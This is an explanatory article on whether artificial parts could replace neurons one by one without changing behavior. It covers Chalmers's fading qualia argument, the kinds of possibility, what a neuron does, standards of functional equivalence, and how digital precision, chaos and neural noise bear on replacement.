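# Could Artificial Parts Replace Neurons Without Changing Behavior? The Natural Possibility of Neural Replacement

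## The replacement scenario and three kinds of possibility

Neural replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. Artificial devices replace a living person's neurons (the cells that carry the brain's fast electrical signals) one by one until none remain, and the person goes on talking and acting exactly as before. Philosophers ask what happens to the person's conscious experience along the way. Those who think it must survive can argue that a machine could be conscious, since the person's brain is now a machine.

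The argument remains influential. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen opposes it in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), but he calls its best-known version "perhaps the strongest argument" for the view that a conscious system need not be made of any particular material. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts about computers with subjective experience, lists gradual replacement among the reasons for thinking such computers are possible.

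### One neuron at a time

The version that later writers discuss most comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He starts by replacing a single neuron with a silicon chip that performs the same local function. Transducers on the chip convert electrical signals and chemical ions from the surrounding tissue into digital form. The chip computes on that digital signal, and effectors convert the result into the electrical and chemical outputs that the neuron would have produced. If the chip gets this input-output function right, the neighboring cells receive the same inputs they would have received from the neuron.

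Next he replaces a neighboring neuron. Two adjacent chips don't need chemistry to communicate, so he replaces the transducers between them with an ordinary digital connection. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry remains only at its edge, where chips meet living cells. A brain made of both neurons and chips is a hybrid. In the last case, every neuron has been replaced, and transducers and effectors remain only where the system connects to the body, to take in signals from the senses and drive the muscles.

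Early in the series, a lone chip among neurons has to sense and release chemicals on every side, while later a chip deep inside a silicon region only exchanges numbers with other chips. The interface problem is therefore worst in the hybrid brains, so one could accept that an all-silicon brain is possible but doubt that it could be reached by replacing one neuron at a time. Mogensen notes this doubt and sets it aside.

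The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a 1980 forerunner of the replacement scenario by Zenon Pylyshyn. In it, integrated circuit chips replace more and more of a speaker's brain cells until the speaker, still talking as before, no longer means anything by the words. Chalmers acknowledges that Savitt in 1980, Cuda in 1985 and John Searle in 1992 discussed similar cases.

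### What the scenario is for

Chalmers wants a law that connects physical systems with experience. Under his principle of organizational invariance, any system that shares a conscious system's functional organization at a fine enough grain has the same kind of experience, whatever it is made of. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) calls consciousness an "organizational invariant".

Functional organization is the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. Chalmers specifies it by the number of components, the possible states of each component, and rules of dependence. The rules determine each component's state from the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and the outputs from the component states. The specification leaves open whether the components are neurons or silicon. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share an organization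 and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the second condition, he remarks, his sleeping twin might count as sharing his organization while certainly not sharing his experiences. A description of the organization is "fine enough" if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks whole neurons are likely a fine enough unit for the brain, though others dispute this.

The principle is a conditional. As Mogensen points out, it could hold even if an isomorph of a human brain can be made only of neurons, glia and the like. It concerns only what an isomorph made of other materials would experience if the laws of nature allowed one.

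Chalmers argues for the principle by assuming that it is false and looking for an implausible consequence. If the all-silicon system at the end of the series, which he names Robot, has no experience but behaves just as the original person does, then experience must disappear somewhere along the way. It might vanish suddenly when one neuron is swapped, but that would require a sharp break in the laws of nature at an arbitrary point, unlike anything found elsewhere. Otherwise it fades gradually, as in the case of Joe, a hybrid about halfway along who is watching a basketball game. Where the original person would see bright red and yellow uniforms, Joe sees tepid pink and murky brown, and he hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. Yet his functional organization has not changed, so he still exclaims over the vivid colors and may even complain about the noise. Joe is conscious and rational,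 but he is mistaken about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, in which case Robot is conscious too.

People often retell the argument as an induction. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), for example, says that one chip makes a negligible difference, so the person's consciousness stays the same, and that repeating the step until no neurons are left shows that the silicon brain must be conscious. This resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap, so even a single grain counts as one. Chalmers denies that he reasons this way. He allows, for the sake of argument, that experience might dwindle by small steps, but objects to what the middle of the series would then contain. He also doesn't claim to have a proof. An opponent can accept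 that Joe is possible, and the argument only shows what else they would have to accept.

The fading qualia argument addresses whether an isomorph has experience, but not what kind of experience it has ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Chalmers addresses the second question with a companion argument, in which a silicon copy of a circuit that makes up no more than a tenth of the system sits beside the original, with a switch between them. If the two circuits produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would repeatedly change the person's experience of a red apple from red to blue and back, and the person would never notice.

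Both arguments depend on the chip working well enough to keep behavior the same. If Joe had begun to stammer, or had remarked that the uniforms looked washed out, there would be no implausible mismatch between his reports and his experience.

### Conceptual, nomological, technological

A thing is conceptually possible if one can describe it without contradiction, even if the laws of nature forbid it. A married bachelor is conceptually impossible because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives a flat earth as an example of something conceptually possible. A perpetual motion machine is also conceptually possible, since nothing in the meanings of the words rules out a wheel that grinds corn forever without fuel.

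Nomological possibility, from the Greek word for law, is stricter. Something is nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature allow it, whether or not anyone could ever build it. The perpetual motion machine is nomologically impossible because it would have to produce energy from nothing, which would violate the conservation of energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) uses travel faster than light as the standard example of something nomologically impossible. Chalmers also calls this kind of possibility natural or empirical.

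Something is technologically possible only if people can build it with methods they have or could realistically develop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour because nobody has yet built a plane that fast. The laws of physics allow such a trip, since a spacecraft in low orbit covers that distance in about twelve minutes. Technological limits change as engineers learn more. In 1900, nobody could make the crossing even in a day.

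If people can build something, the laws of nature allow it, and if the laws allow it, it can be described without contradiction. The reverse does not follow: a coherent description of a silicon neuron shows that one is conceptually possible, but a perpetual motion machine can also be described coherently, and the laws of nature forbid it.

Philosophers recognize a further kind, metaphysical possibility, which concerns how the world could have been in the broadest sense. They disagree about whether the laws of nature could have been different. This disagreement does not affect the question about neurons, which concerns only what the actual laws permit.

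Chalmers says explicitly that he is concerned with nomological possibility. He grants that we can make sense of a silicon copy of a person with no inner life, but remarks that we can also make sense of a world without relativity, and that this does not falsify Einstein. Two questions about the laws of nature are easy to confuse. The first is whether the laws allow a functional isomorph of a conscious person that itself lacks experience. Chalmers argues that they very probably do not. The second is whether they allow an artificial isomorph of a brain at all, with or without experience. He discusses this much more briefly, saying that he sees no reason to think the laws forbid it, though he concedes that the replacement may be technologically impossible.

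### What a neuron does

The difficulty of the second question depends on what the chip would have to take over. A typical neuron has three parts. Branching dendrites collect signals from other cells, the cell body, or soma, combines them, and a thin fiber called the axon carries the result away, sometimes over several centimeters. In *Neuronal Dynamics*, Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues compare these parts to an input device, a central processor and an output device.

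The signals are changes in voltage. A neuron's outer membrane is a good insulator, and when the cell is at rest, its interior is at about −65 millivolts relative to its surroundings. Inputs push this membrane voltage up or down. One excitatory input raises it by roughly 1 millivolt before the effect fades. When there are only a few inputs, their effects approximately add up. If enough of them arrive close together, the voltage reaches a threshold about 20 to 30 millivolts above rest and then shoots up in a pulse of about 100 millivolts, called an action potential or spike, which lasts one or two thousandths of a second. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20 to 50 incoming spikes within a short time window to trigger one.

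A spike keeps its shape as it travels down the axon, and one spike from a given neuron looks much like the next. The textbook view is therefore that the number and timing of spikes carry the information. Immediately after firing, a neuron cannot fire again, and for a while longer it needs a stronger input to fire, so its response to an input depends on its recent firing.

An axon meets another neuron at a synapse. At the most common type of synapse, the signal changes from electrical to chemical and back. The arriving spike triggers a chain of biochemical steps that releases a neurotransmitter, a signalling chemical, into a tiny gap between the two cells. Receptors in the receiving cell's membrane detect the transmitter. Channels then open, either directly or after further chemical reactions, and ions, which are charged atoms, flow into the cell and shift its voltage. This shift brings the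 cell closer to firing at an excitatory synapse and further from firing at an inhibitory one. Some neurons also have gap junctions, where membrane proteins connect two cells electrically, without a transmitter.

A single neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, often connects to more than 10,000 others. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that one cubic millimeter of cortex contains more than 10,000 cell bodies and several kilometers of "wires". Even on this simplified account, the first chip in the series would have to handle thousands of contacts, most of them chemical, in tissue with very little spare room.

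The last case in the series requires tens of billions of chips. The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traces that number to a study of four male brains and finds that a later study of five female brains using the same technique gave a markedly lower average. He argues that the combined data support no estimate more precise than a range of 61 to 99 billion.

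Neurons are also only about half of the brain's cells. Most of the others are glia, which *Interfacing with the Brain*, a 2025 review, puts at about 85 billion. *The dual effects of anesthetics on glial cells* describes the main types. Oligodendrocytes wrap axons in an insulating layer that helps signals travel efficiently, microglia are the brain's resident immune cells, and astrocytes, among other tasks, adjust transmission at synapses. Astrocytes fire no spikes, but they have their own calcium signals. According to *Astrocytic timekeepers and their influence on brain waste clearance in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, they contact up to thousands of synapses and regulate how neurons process information there. Gerstner and colleagues' decision in 2014 to leave glia out of their account, as "supporter" cells with no direct part in information processing, now looks outdated. Exactly how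 glia fit into neuronal circuits is still poorly understood.

Chalmers says in a parenthesis that if glia play a non-trivial role, they belong to the functional organization and chips will replace them as well. This keeps the scenario consistent, but it could double the number of cells to replace, and nobody can yet fully specify what glia do.

The scenario assumes from its first step that an artificial part can do everything the neuron does for the cells around it. Chalmers describes this part in a few sentences before moving on to Joe and Robot. Can such a part exist?

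## What a replacement part would have to preserve

To design a replacement part, an engineer would need to know which of the neuron's effects the part must reproduce and how closely. An instruction to do what the neuron does would be too vague. A neuron fires spikes and releases transmitter, but it also has a color and a weight, which the part need not match.

### Components, states and rules

Chalmers's definition of functional organization gives the specification its form. Suppose a brain has *n* components. Write sᵢ(t) for the state of component *i* at time *t*, x(t) for the inputs that reach the brain from outside, and y(t) for its outputs. The functional organization is then a set of rules:

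sᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t)), with one function fᵢ for each component, and

y(t + 1) = g(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t)).

A physical system realizes this organization if one can divide it into *n* physical parts that each have enough possible states and that causally depend on one another according to the rules.

Every system has many organizations, depending on how finely one divides it. Chalmers says that a brain divided very coarsely is probably a two-component system, with one component for each hemisphere. His principle requires only a division fine enough to determine the person's behavioral dispositions.

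The choice of grain is constrained, because at some grains no correct rules exist. *Is the mind a program?*, a forum post skeptical of simulating minds on ordinary computers, calls a level of description causally closed if its present state is enough to predict its later state without finer details. If the concentration of some transmitter affects which neurons fire next, no rule based only on which neurons are firing now will be correct, and the description's states have to include the concentration. Closure comes in degrees. One commenter on the post points out that even a laptop lacks strict closure, since a loose wire can change what the machine does and descriptions of its software don't include loose wires.

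It is also not settled that the components are neurons. The philosopher Rosa Cao notes in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that a single dendrite, or a group of them, can produce spikes and release transmitter locally while rarely affecting the cell body. The dendrite may be the better unit for some purposes. Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on organization and not on material, also disagree about which level of organization matters. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes at least five varieties of functionalism by the level each treats as critical for consciousness.

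### Behavior, local function and inner processes

A designer could try to preserve any of three things. The least demanding is the person's outward behavior, which requires the hybrid to speak and move as the original person would have in every situation. A stricter target is each neuron's local function, which requires the replacement to affect the surrounding cells as the neuron would have, whatever inputs it receives. The strictest is the neuron's internal processes, which requires, for example, that ions cross a membrane in the replacement as they do in the cell.

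A part that matches a neuron's inner processes also matches its local function, since a neuron's outputs result from what happens inside it. Matching every local function preserves outward behavior, provided that the parts have the same connections and start in corresponding states, because each part then sends its neighbors the signals they would have received anyway, and so on through to the muscles. But behavior can stay the same without every local function matching, and a part can match a neuron's local function without matching its inner processes.

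Parts with the same local function can work through different inner processes. An AND gate, for example, is a circuit element that outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. The philosopher Johannes Brinz (2026) observes in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* that most AND gates work with voltages but some work with magnetization.

Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment Blockhead shows that outward behavior does not determine the local functions. In Pelczar's version, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, a computer replaces a person's brain and controls the body by radio. It runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. Each row pairs a possible state of the sense organs with a state of the muscles, and gives the number of the sheet to open next. Someone has filled in the rows so that the body behaves, and is disposed to behave, exactly as it would have with its brain. Yet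 nothing in the computer plays the role of any particular neuron. Most functionalists would deny that Blockhead has a mind, but Pelczar argues that the right inputs and outputs at the brain's surface are enough for a mind, whatever happens between them.

Chalmers's argument uses local function. He requires only that the chip have "the right input/output function", and its internal workings matter so little to him that he is willing to replace the neurons with tiny people. He suggests that these people could then take on one another's tasks until one person does all the work and keeps a written record of every component's state.

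For Chalmers, preserving outward behavior is not enough, as his reply to Searle shows. Searle imagined a patient who goes blind partway through the replacement, wants to cry out, and hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that the system has no room for this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and it would be strange if the chips supported the thought on their own. This answer depends on every part keeping its local function. If the chips only made the patient say the right words while sending odd signals to the rest of the brain, the remaining neurons could be doing something new, and Searle's case would be possible again.

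Cao proposes to count the changes a unit makes to itself among its outputs, because they alter how it will respond later. Suppose a neuron receives the same burst of input twice, a minute apart. The first burst strengthens a synapse, so the neuron fires one spike the first time and two the second. A chip that always fires one spike gets the first response right but has the wrong function, because the right function depends on the whole history of inputs, not only the latest one. Cao allows that one might ignore such learning when duplicating a brain over a few hundred milliseconds, though she adds that self-modification may matter even then for adaptation and stability. Joe's replacement parts would have to work for much longer, through a basketball game.

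Local function in this fuller sense already constrains the inside of the part. If two histories would lead a neuron to respond differently to some later input, the part must also register the difference between them somehow. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) includes a general version of this point: two systems with the same complete input-output profile at an interface have the same abstract structure, as far as that interface can reveal it. The paper does not treat this as sufficient for consciousness, which on its account would also depend on internal causal organization. Someone who shares that view may want the part to match the neuron's inner processes as well. But requiring this at the outset would prejudge Chalmers's argument, which is meant to test whether anything beyond functional organization matters.

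### Exact, statistical and approximate equivalence

How closely must the part match the neuron's local function? A history *h* consists of the neuron's starting state, the inputs it has received since and the outputs it has already produced. N(h) is the neuron's next output after that history, and R(h) is the replacement part's. Each output includes the time at which it occurs.

The part is exactly equivalent to the neuron if R(h) = N(h) for every history h that could arise in a living brain. It then produces the same outputs at the same times as the neuron would have.

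Neurons are noisy, however, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Statistical equivalence allows for this by requiring that, for every history *h* and every possible output *y*, the probability that R(h) = y equals the probability that N(h) = y.

Suppose a neuron fires with probability one half each time it receives a pulse, independently of its earlier responses. A replacement chip that does the same, using its own random source, would be statistically equivalent to the neuron. But on any given pulse there is an even chance that one would fire and the other would not, and the chance that they would agree on ten pulses in a row is 1 in 1,024. So the chip fails exact equivalence almost immediately. If the neuron's noise is truly random, there may be no fact about what the neuron would have done on a particular occasion, in which case no chip could be exactly equivalent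 to it.

A replacement part can match a neuron's average firing rate without being statistically equivalent to it. Suppose a neuron has an even chance of firing on each pulse it receives. A chip that fired on every second pulse would have the same average, but it would never fire on two pulses in a row, as the neuron sometimes would. Even if every chip is statistically equivalent to the neuron it replaces, the whole brain may not have the right statistics. If a shared disturbance tends to make two neighboring neurons fire together, two chips with separate random sources could each fire with the right probability but lose that tendency, unless the designers count the disturbance as an input.

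Approximate equivalence requires a measure *d* of the distance between two outputs and a tolerance ε. The part qualifies if d(R(h), N(h)) ≤ ε for every relevant history. For instance, one might require the same number of spikes, each within a millisecond of the neuron's. Philosophers of science already judge models this way. Brinz borrows Michael Weisberg's idea of "dynamic fidelity", under which a model is adequate if measurements of the real system stay within an accepted margin of the model's predictions. A tolerance for single outputs does not limit the total error over a million outputs, so a full specification must also state how long the match has to last.

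An exactly equivalent part is also statistically equivalent, and approximately equivalent at any tolerance. A chip that delayed every spike by half a millisecond would pass the one-millisecond test but would be neither exactly nor statistically equivalent. The randomly firing chip is statistically equivalent but fails the one-millisecond test, because it can omit spikes entirely and the test permits only small differences in timing.

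Chalmers writes that the chip performs "precisely the same local function" as the neuron, which sounds like exact equivalence, but his clause about behavior suggests a looser requirement.

### A millisecond here or there

Some philosophers doubt that "precisely the same function" means anything definite. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that philosophers have got used to speaking as if a brain could have a perfect functional duplicate, and that this does not really make sense. His main example is timing. Some facts about timing clearly matter to how a brain works, such as whether two parallel processes coincide. Others probably don't matter much, but a system in which they differ is still doing something slightly different, so it is unclear whether a duplicate in which one process takes a millisecond longer is still perfect. Godfrey-Smith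 calls the question of how much fidelity a perfect duplicate needs "ill-posed", because he thinks there are only degrees of functional similarity. He thinks philosophers overlooked this because they had computer programs in mind. Everyone agrees that Microsoft Word runs on two different machines, even if it runs faster on one of them.

"Ill-posed" may be slightly too strong. Exact equivalence to a neuron without noise is a clear idea, since it means no difference at all. But probably nothing made of a different material would meet that standard, and a real neuron would not meet it on a second trial either. Godfrey-Smith notes that neurons don't respond to the "same" stimulus twice in the same way. His objection is sound in a more modest form. Anyone who wants a duplicate that could exist has to choose a tolerance, and the notion of function alone does not determine one.

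Chalmers's behavioral clause seems to supply it by requiring only that the part be faithful enough to preserve the person's behavioral dispositions. Godfrey-Smith replies that sameness of behavior is also a matter of degree. A person who lifts an arm twice may lift it a millimeter higher the second time. Because people's behavior changes anyway as they learn and age, he judges "unchanged" behavior by comparing two possible histories of one person, one with the replacement and one without. He expects these histories to differ in many small ways.

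Behavior has no natural grain when it is described as bodily movement. The height of an arm and the onset of a syllable vary continuously, so any line between "same" and "different" is somebody's choice. Actions have a coarser grain. Joe's remark that the uniforms are bright red is the same remark if it begins a millisecond later, and no speaker could repeat a sentence with that precision anyway. But timing matters to actions too, as Cao points out. A player whose hands close half a second late misses the ball. The tolerable delay depends on the activity, and it is far smaller for a drummer than for someone writing a letter.

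Actions therefore provide a rough tolerance for the whole person, but not for each part. A neuron just below its threshold either fires or doesn't, and someone torn between two words says one or the other, so a tiny difference in one part could in principle lead to what anyone would count as a different action. The tolerance for speech may be tens of milliseconds, but we can't simply apply it to each chip.

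A looser tolerance could suffice for the case of Joe, since his vivid reports of faded colors would be just as mistaken if they came a millisecond late. Godfrey-Smith replies that if the parts match only approximately, nobody is entitled to assume that experience stays the same. It might change a little at first and then a lot. Chalmers has appealed to neural noise to argue that a close approximation is good enough for our cognitive capacities. Godfrey-Smith thinks that biological properties probably matter to consciousness, but he uses his objection only to remove a reason for assuming that they don't. He makes his positive case separately, from features of nervous systems such as large-scale electrical oscillations.

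Requiring a replacement part to match a neuron in ever more detail would avoid the need to choose a tolerance, but it would also rule out more kinds of parts. Cao notes, quoting the philosopher William Lycan, that "neuron" can itself be a functional description. If the organization that matters is fine enough, only something very like a neuron will have it, and functionalism ends up restricting minds to creatures built much as we are.

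### Simulating a neuron and duplicating one

Brinz offers a way to make "very like a neuron" more precise. On his account, a scientific model consists of a mathematical structure and an interpretation. The interpretation specifies which measurable properties the variables stand for and which causal processes drive the changes. A system *simulates* a target, relative to a model, if the system's measurable properties map onto the model's mathematical states.

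To *duplicate* the target relative to that model, a system must meet three conditions. Its measurable properties must correspond one to one with the model's states and preserve their structure. These properties must be the same ones the model's variables stand for. The causal processes the model describes must also govern the system.

He illustrates this with a simple model of a forest fire. Each cell in a grid is empty, holds an unburned tree or holds a burning one, and fire spreads from burning trees to their neighbors. A laptop running the model simulates a fire, using charged and uncharged capacitors to represent the trees. Now suppose some students put candles on a chessboard and light or remove them according to the rules. The candles really burn, so the system has the right properties, but the students, rather than heat, spread the fire. If they instead lay out matches close enough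 to ignite one another and light the one in the middle, they have duplicated the forest fire relative to the model.

A duplicate therefore does not have to copy the original in every respect. An artificial heart made of metal and ceramic duplicates a human heart relative to a model of fluid flow. A heart printed from human tissue duplicates a human heart relative to an anatomical model, although it cannot function as one.

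For the brain, Brinz starts from a 2008 model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, with a million neurons and half a billion synapses, and derives six criteria. A duplicate would need spiking, ion transport, synapses that depend on dopamine and enzymes, short-term and long-term plasticity, the right connections, and parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses. He thinks existing devices meet nearly all of these criteria separately, but that no device comes close to meeting them together.

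Brinz sets a looser standard for duplicating only the brain's computations, and the material doesn't matter for meeting it. Digital chips still don't meet it, because when a simulated neuron's activity doubles, the charges that encode that activity as a number don't double. An analog chip that represents activity by a voltage could meet it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that even people who think the right computation is enough for consciousness can deny that digital machines are conscious, if they think the computation has to be analog.

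Chalmers's chip only simulates the inside of a neuron, using numbers to represent voltages and concentrations. At its edge, it has to release real transmitter and pass real current, because a living neighbor does not respond to numbers that represent them. The chip must therefore duplicate the neuron relative to a model of what passes between cells, at least until its neighbors are chips too.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta doubts that one can duplicate a neuron's edge and only simulate its interior. In a 2024 passage quoted by Brinz, she writes that the perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron "would have to be something more like a duplicate", and that building one would require going well beyond electronics. She sees no boundary in the brain between processing information and keeping the cell alive, and so no safe way to decide which details to leave out. She compares the perfect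 equivalent to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that is accurate enough only because it is as large as the empire it depicts. Her claim is about nomological possibility, or what the laws of nature allow, and it leaves room for conscious machines built from living, metabolizing material.

Even if a neuron's outputs depend on thousands of chemical details, it doesn't follow that only those chemicals could produce them. For example, one AND gate's output may depend on voltages and another's on magnetization. To show that a neuron is different, one would have to go through the details and explain why nothing else could have the same effects. Chirimuuta's claim is also most plausible for exact equivalence. If small differences in output are allowed, designers can ignore any detail whose effects stay within that limit, and she accepts that neurons keep performing while the composition of their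 membranes changes. Chalmers similarly observes that molecules in the brain are constantly changing while their functional roles stay much the same. This is some evidence that the brain tolerates substitution, though swapping one protein molecule for another is a much smaller change than swapping protein for silicon.

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), Chirimuuta shifts the question to feasibility. She calls a system practically medium independent if some formal description of it is rich enough to account for its behavior and people could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. She thinks brains fail this test because they exploit the particular properties of living cells, and an imitation in other materials would require drastically more resources. She also cautions that if a computer model of neurons leaves out chemistry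 and still predicts well, its makers chose their omissions well for their purpose, but it does not follow that the brain runs the model's equations. High resource demands alone, however, seldom make something nomologically impossible. On her own account, they do so only when a computation would require cosmic amounts of time, energy and space, such as a planet-sized computer using all of the sun's energy for a billion years.

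## Continuous dynamics, noise and accumulated error

Even if an engineer knew everything that matters about a neuron and had unlimited resources, a digital chip would still differ from the cell in one respect. A neuron's membrane voltage, the ion concentrations on either side of the membrane and the start time of its next spike can all vary by arbitrarily small amounts. A digital chip stores each quantity as one of a finite number of values and updates it only when a clock ticks.

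In a chaotic system, small errors grow. Chalmers considers the objection that if the brain is chaotic, a tiny rounding error at one stage could lead to large differences later, so every digital simulation would diverge from the continuous original. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), lists continuous variables, random elements and chaos among the things that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, cannot compute exactly. He writes that digital approximations of them "will generally not be exact", and that a machine can match a random process only in its distribution, never in a specific instance. He adds that the theory of computation specifies only the order of steps, whereas in a brain the exact timing may matter too. A person whose neurons had all been replaced by slightly inexact chips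 might then behave quite differently from the original.

Seth's claim is about exactness. A process that digital computers can't calculate exactly can still be one they can approximate to any desired accuracy. The feasibility of replacement therefore depends on how accurate a replacement part must be, and for how long.

### A digital neuron, step by step

Modelers often use a simplified neuron called the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Between spikes it follows one equation:

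τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + RI

Here V is the membrane voltage, E its resting value, I the incoming current and R the membrane's resistance. The current pushes the voltage up, while charge leaking through the membrane pulls it back toward E. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. When V reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike, resets the voltage and holds it there briefly.

Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, use a τ of 10 milliseconds, a resistance of 40 megohms, a resting voltage of −65 millivolts, a threshold of −50 millivolts and a pause of 2 milliseconds after each spike. If a steady current of 0.5 nanoamperes flows in, RI is 20 millivolts, so the voltage heads for −45. Starting from rest, it follows

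V(t) = −65 + 20(1 − e^(−t/10)),

with t in milliseconds, and it crosses the threshold after 10 ln 4, or 13.86, milliseconds.

A chip could do the same job by storing the voltage as a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 values. Spread over 100 millivolts, these values lie about 1.5 microvolts apart, so rounding to the nearest one changes the voltage by at most 0.76 microvolts. If the chip's clock ticks every tenth of a millisecond, it registers the spike at 13.9 milliseconds. Nearly all of the chip's delay comes from the clock. Rounding typically shifts the spike by only a few thousandths of a millisecond, because the rounding errors partly cancel and the leak keeps removing old ones. A voltage error shrinks to 37 percent of its size after 10 milliseconds and to less than 1 percent after 50.

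Small errors do more harm when they all point the same way. The clock can delay a spike but never advance it, so at this current the chip fires about 0.2 percent less often than the equation requires. The error is worse if the current drops until the voltage is heading for −49.95 millivolts, just above the threshold. Under the equation, the neuron fires after 57 milliseconds and then about 17 times a second, but the chip never fires. As the voltage nears its target, the increase due at each tick becomes smaller than half the gap between two storable values, and the chip rounds it down to zero. The voltage stalls about 0.08 millivolts below its target, which is short of the threshold.

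Engineers can fix both faults. With 32 bits instead of 16, the voltage gets to within about a billionth of a volt of its target, and software can estimate when the voltage crossed the threshold between two ticks. Adding random noise to the voltage before rounding also prevents the stall.

### How fast small errors grow

Small voltage errors fade in a single neuron of this kind, but they may persist in a network. If an error makes a neuron fire when it should have stayed silent, thousands of other cells receive a full-sized spike, and some of them will be close enough to threshold for it to affect their firing.

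In a chaotic system, a small difference between two runs at first grows roughly exponentially:

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

Let δ₀ be the initial difference between the two runs, λ its exponential growth rate, and 1 a complete difference. If, for example, δ₀ is 10⁻⁶ and λ is 10 per second, the runs differ completely after ln(10⁶)/10, or about 1.4, seconds. Each additional binary digit of precision delays this by only 0.07 seconds. At this rate, a chip would need more than 40,000 binary digits for each quantity to follow one particular brain through the 48 minutes of a professional basketball game, which is far more precision than any neuron maintains in its voltage.

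Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, tested how sensitive the cortex is to noise, using a detailed computer model of a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the complete state of the simulation and resumed it twice, changing only the random numbers that drove the model's noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the membrane voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as those in unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, they had no detectable resemblance.

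The noise explained only part of this. When Nolte and colleagues fixed all the random numbers, runs with and without one added spike in a single neuron still diverged completely, though more slowly. So did runs that differed only by a tiny pulse of current, which shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds, about the size of the error from the chip's clock described above. They also ran each neuron in isolation, replaying its earlier inputs so that the network could not amplify any differences. An extra incoming spike then caused only a small disturbance that soon died away. In this model, at least, the chaos arises from the network, and runs of a single cell given the same input stay close together.

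Experiments on living animals support the same conclusion. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from inside neurons in the part of the rat cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron led to about 28 additional spikes among the cells it connects to and detectably increased firing in the surrounding network.

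In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to trigger spikes in single neurons in the visual cortex of six awake mice while filming 100 to 300 neighboring cells. They tested 54 neurons, with roughly 100 to 150 trials each, and usually added one to seven spikes at a time, which is within the normal range for these cells. About 15 percent of the neighbors fired more in the following 132 milliseconds, and fewer than 1 percent fired less. Direct connections can't account for so many, because each of these neurons connects to only about 5 to 8 percent of its neighbors.

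Occasionally the effect reaches behavior. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating a single neuron in an animal's motor cortex made a whisker move. An error in one chip could therefore affect behavior too. A hybrid would lose exact agreement with the original brain almost at once, and better chips would delay this only slightly.

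### Chalmers's reply from noise

Chalmers replies that the brain cannot rely on unlimited precision either, because random background fluctuations disturb every process in a cell and swamp any detail below a certain scale, for example one part in 10¹⁰. A simulation that tracks the brain to this precision, or to one part in 10²⁰ for safety, does as well as the brain can reliably do. It may behave differently from the brain on a given occasion, but only in a way the brain might have behaved if its noise had been slightly different. Designers can also imitate the noise.

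Even with the safety margin, the simulation soon diverges from the brain's actual path. At the illustrative error growth rate of 10 per second, a precision of one part in 10¹⁰ keeps the two in agreement for 2.3 seconds, and one part in 10²⁰ for 4.6 seconds. Chalmers accepts this, but his point is about capacities. A person's next word may depend on whether one ion channel happened to open, but their ability to talk cannot, because an ability that required the noise to turn out one particular way would nearly always fail.

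Chalmers's reply should require the chip to be statistically equivalent to the neuron, not just to produce outputs that the neuron could have produced. If a chip always responded a millisecond earlier than the neuron's average, each response might be one the neuron could have given, but a hundred in a row would be very unlike the neuron. His argument therefore requires designers to imitate the neuron's noise, which he suggests only as an optional extra.

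### How noisy neurons are

The reply also depends on neurons being noisy enough to hide a chip's errors. Every neuron has at least thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in any electrical circuit. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* (Singh and Levy, 2017) calculates this noise for a large cortical neuron as √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the body's temperature and C is the cell's capacitance (its capacity to store charge), and gets 4.2 microvolts. Even this is nearly three times the gap between adjacent values on a 16-bit chip, and the paper ranks thermal noise as the least important of the three noise sources it considers.

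The second source is the random opening and closing of sodium channels, and the third and largest is the random arrival of signals at synapses. Singh and Levy ran a detailed model of the neuron a thousand times with a steady current, so that only the channels varied, and the time to the first spike varied by about 0.15 milliseconds. With randomly timed synaptic input instead, it varied by about 1.1 milliseconds. A chip with a clock interval of 0.1 milliseconds makes timing errors smaller than either. However, the larger figure may overstate the noise. If the incoming signals carry information, some of the variation in their arrival times is part of that information, and a replacement chip would receive the same signals as the neuron.

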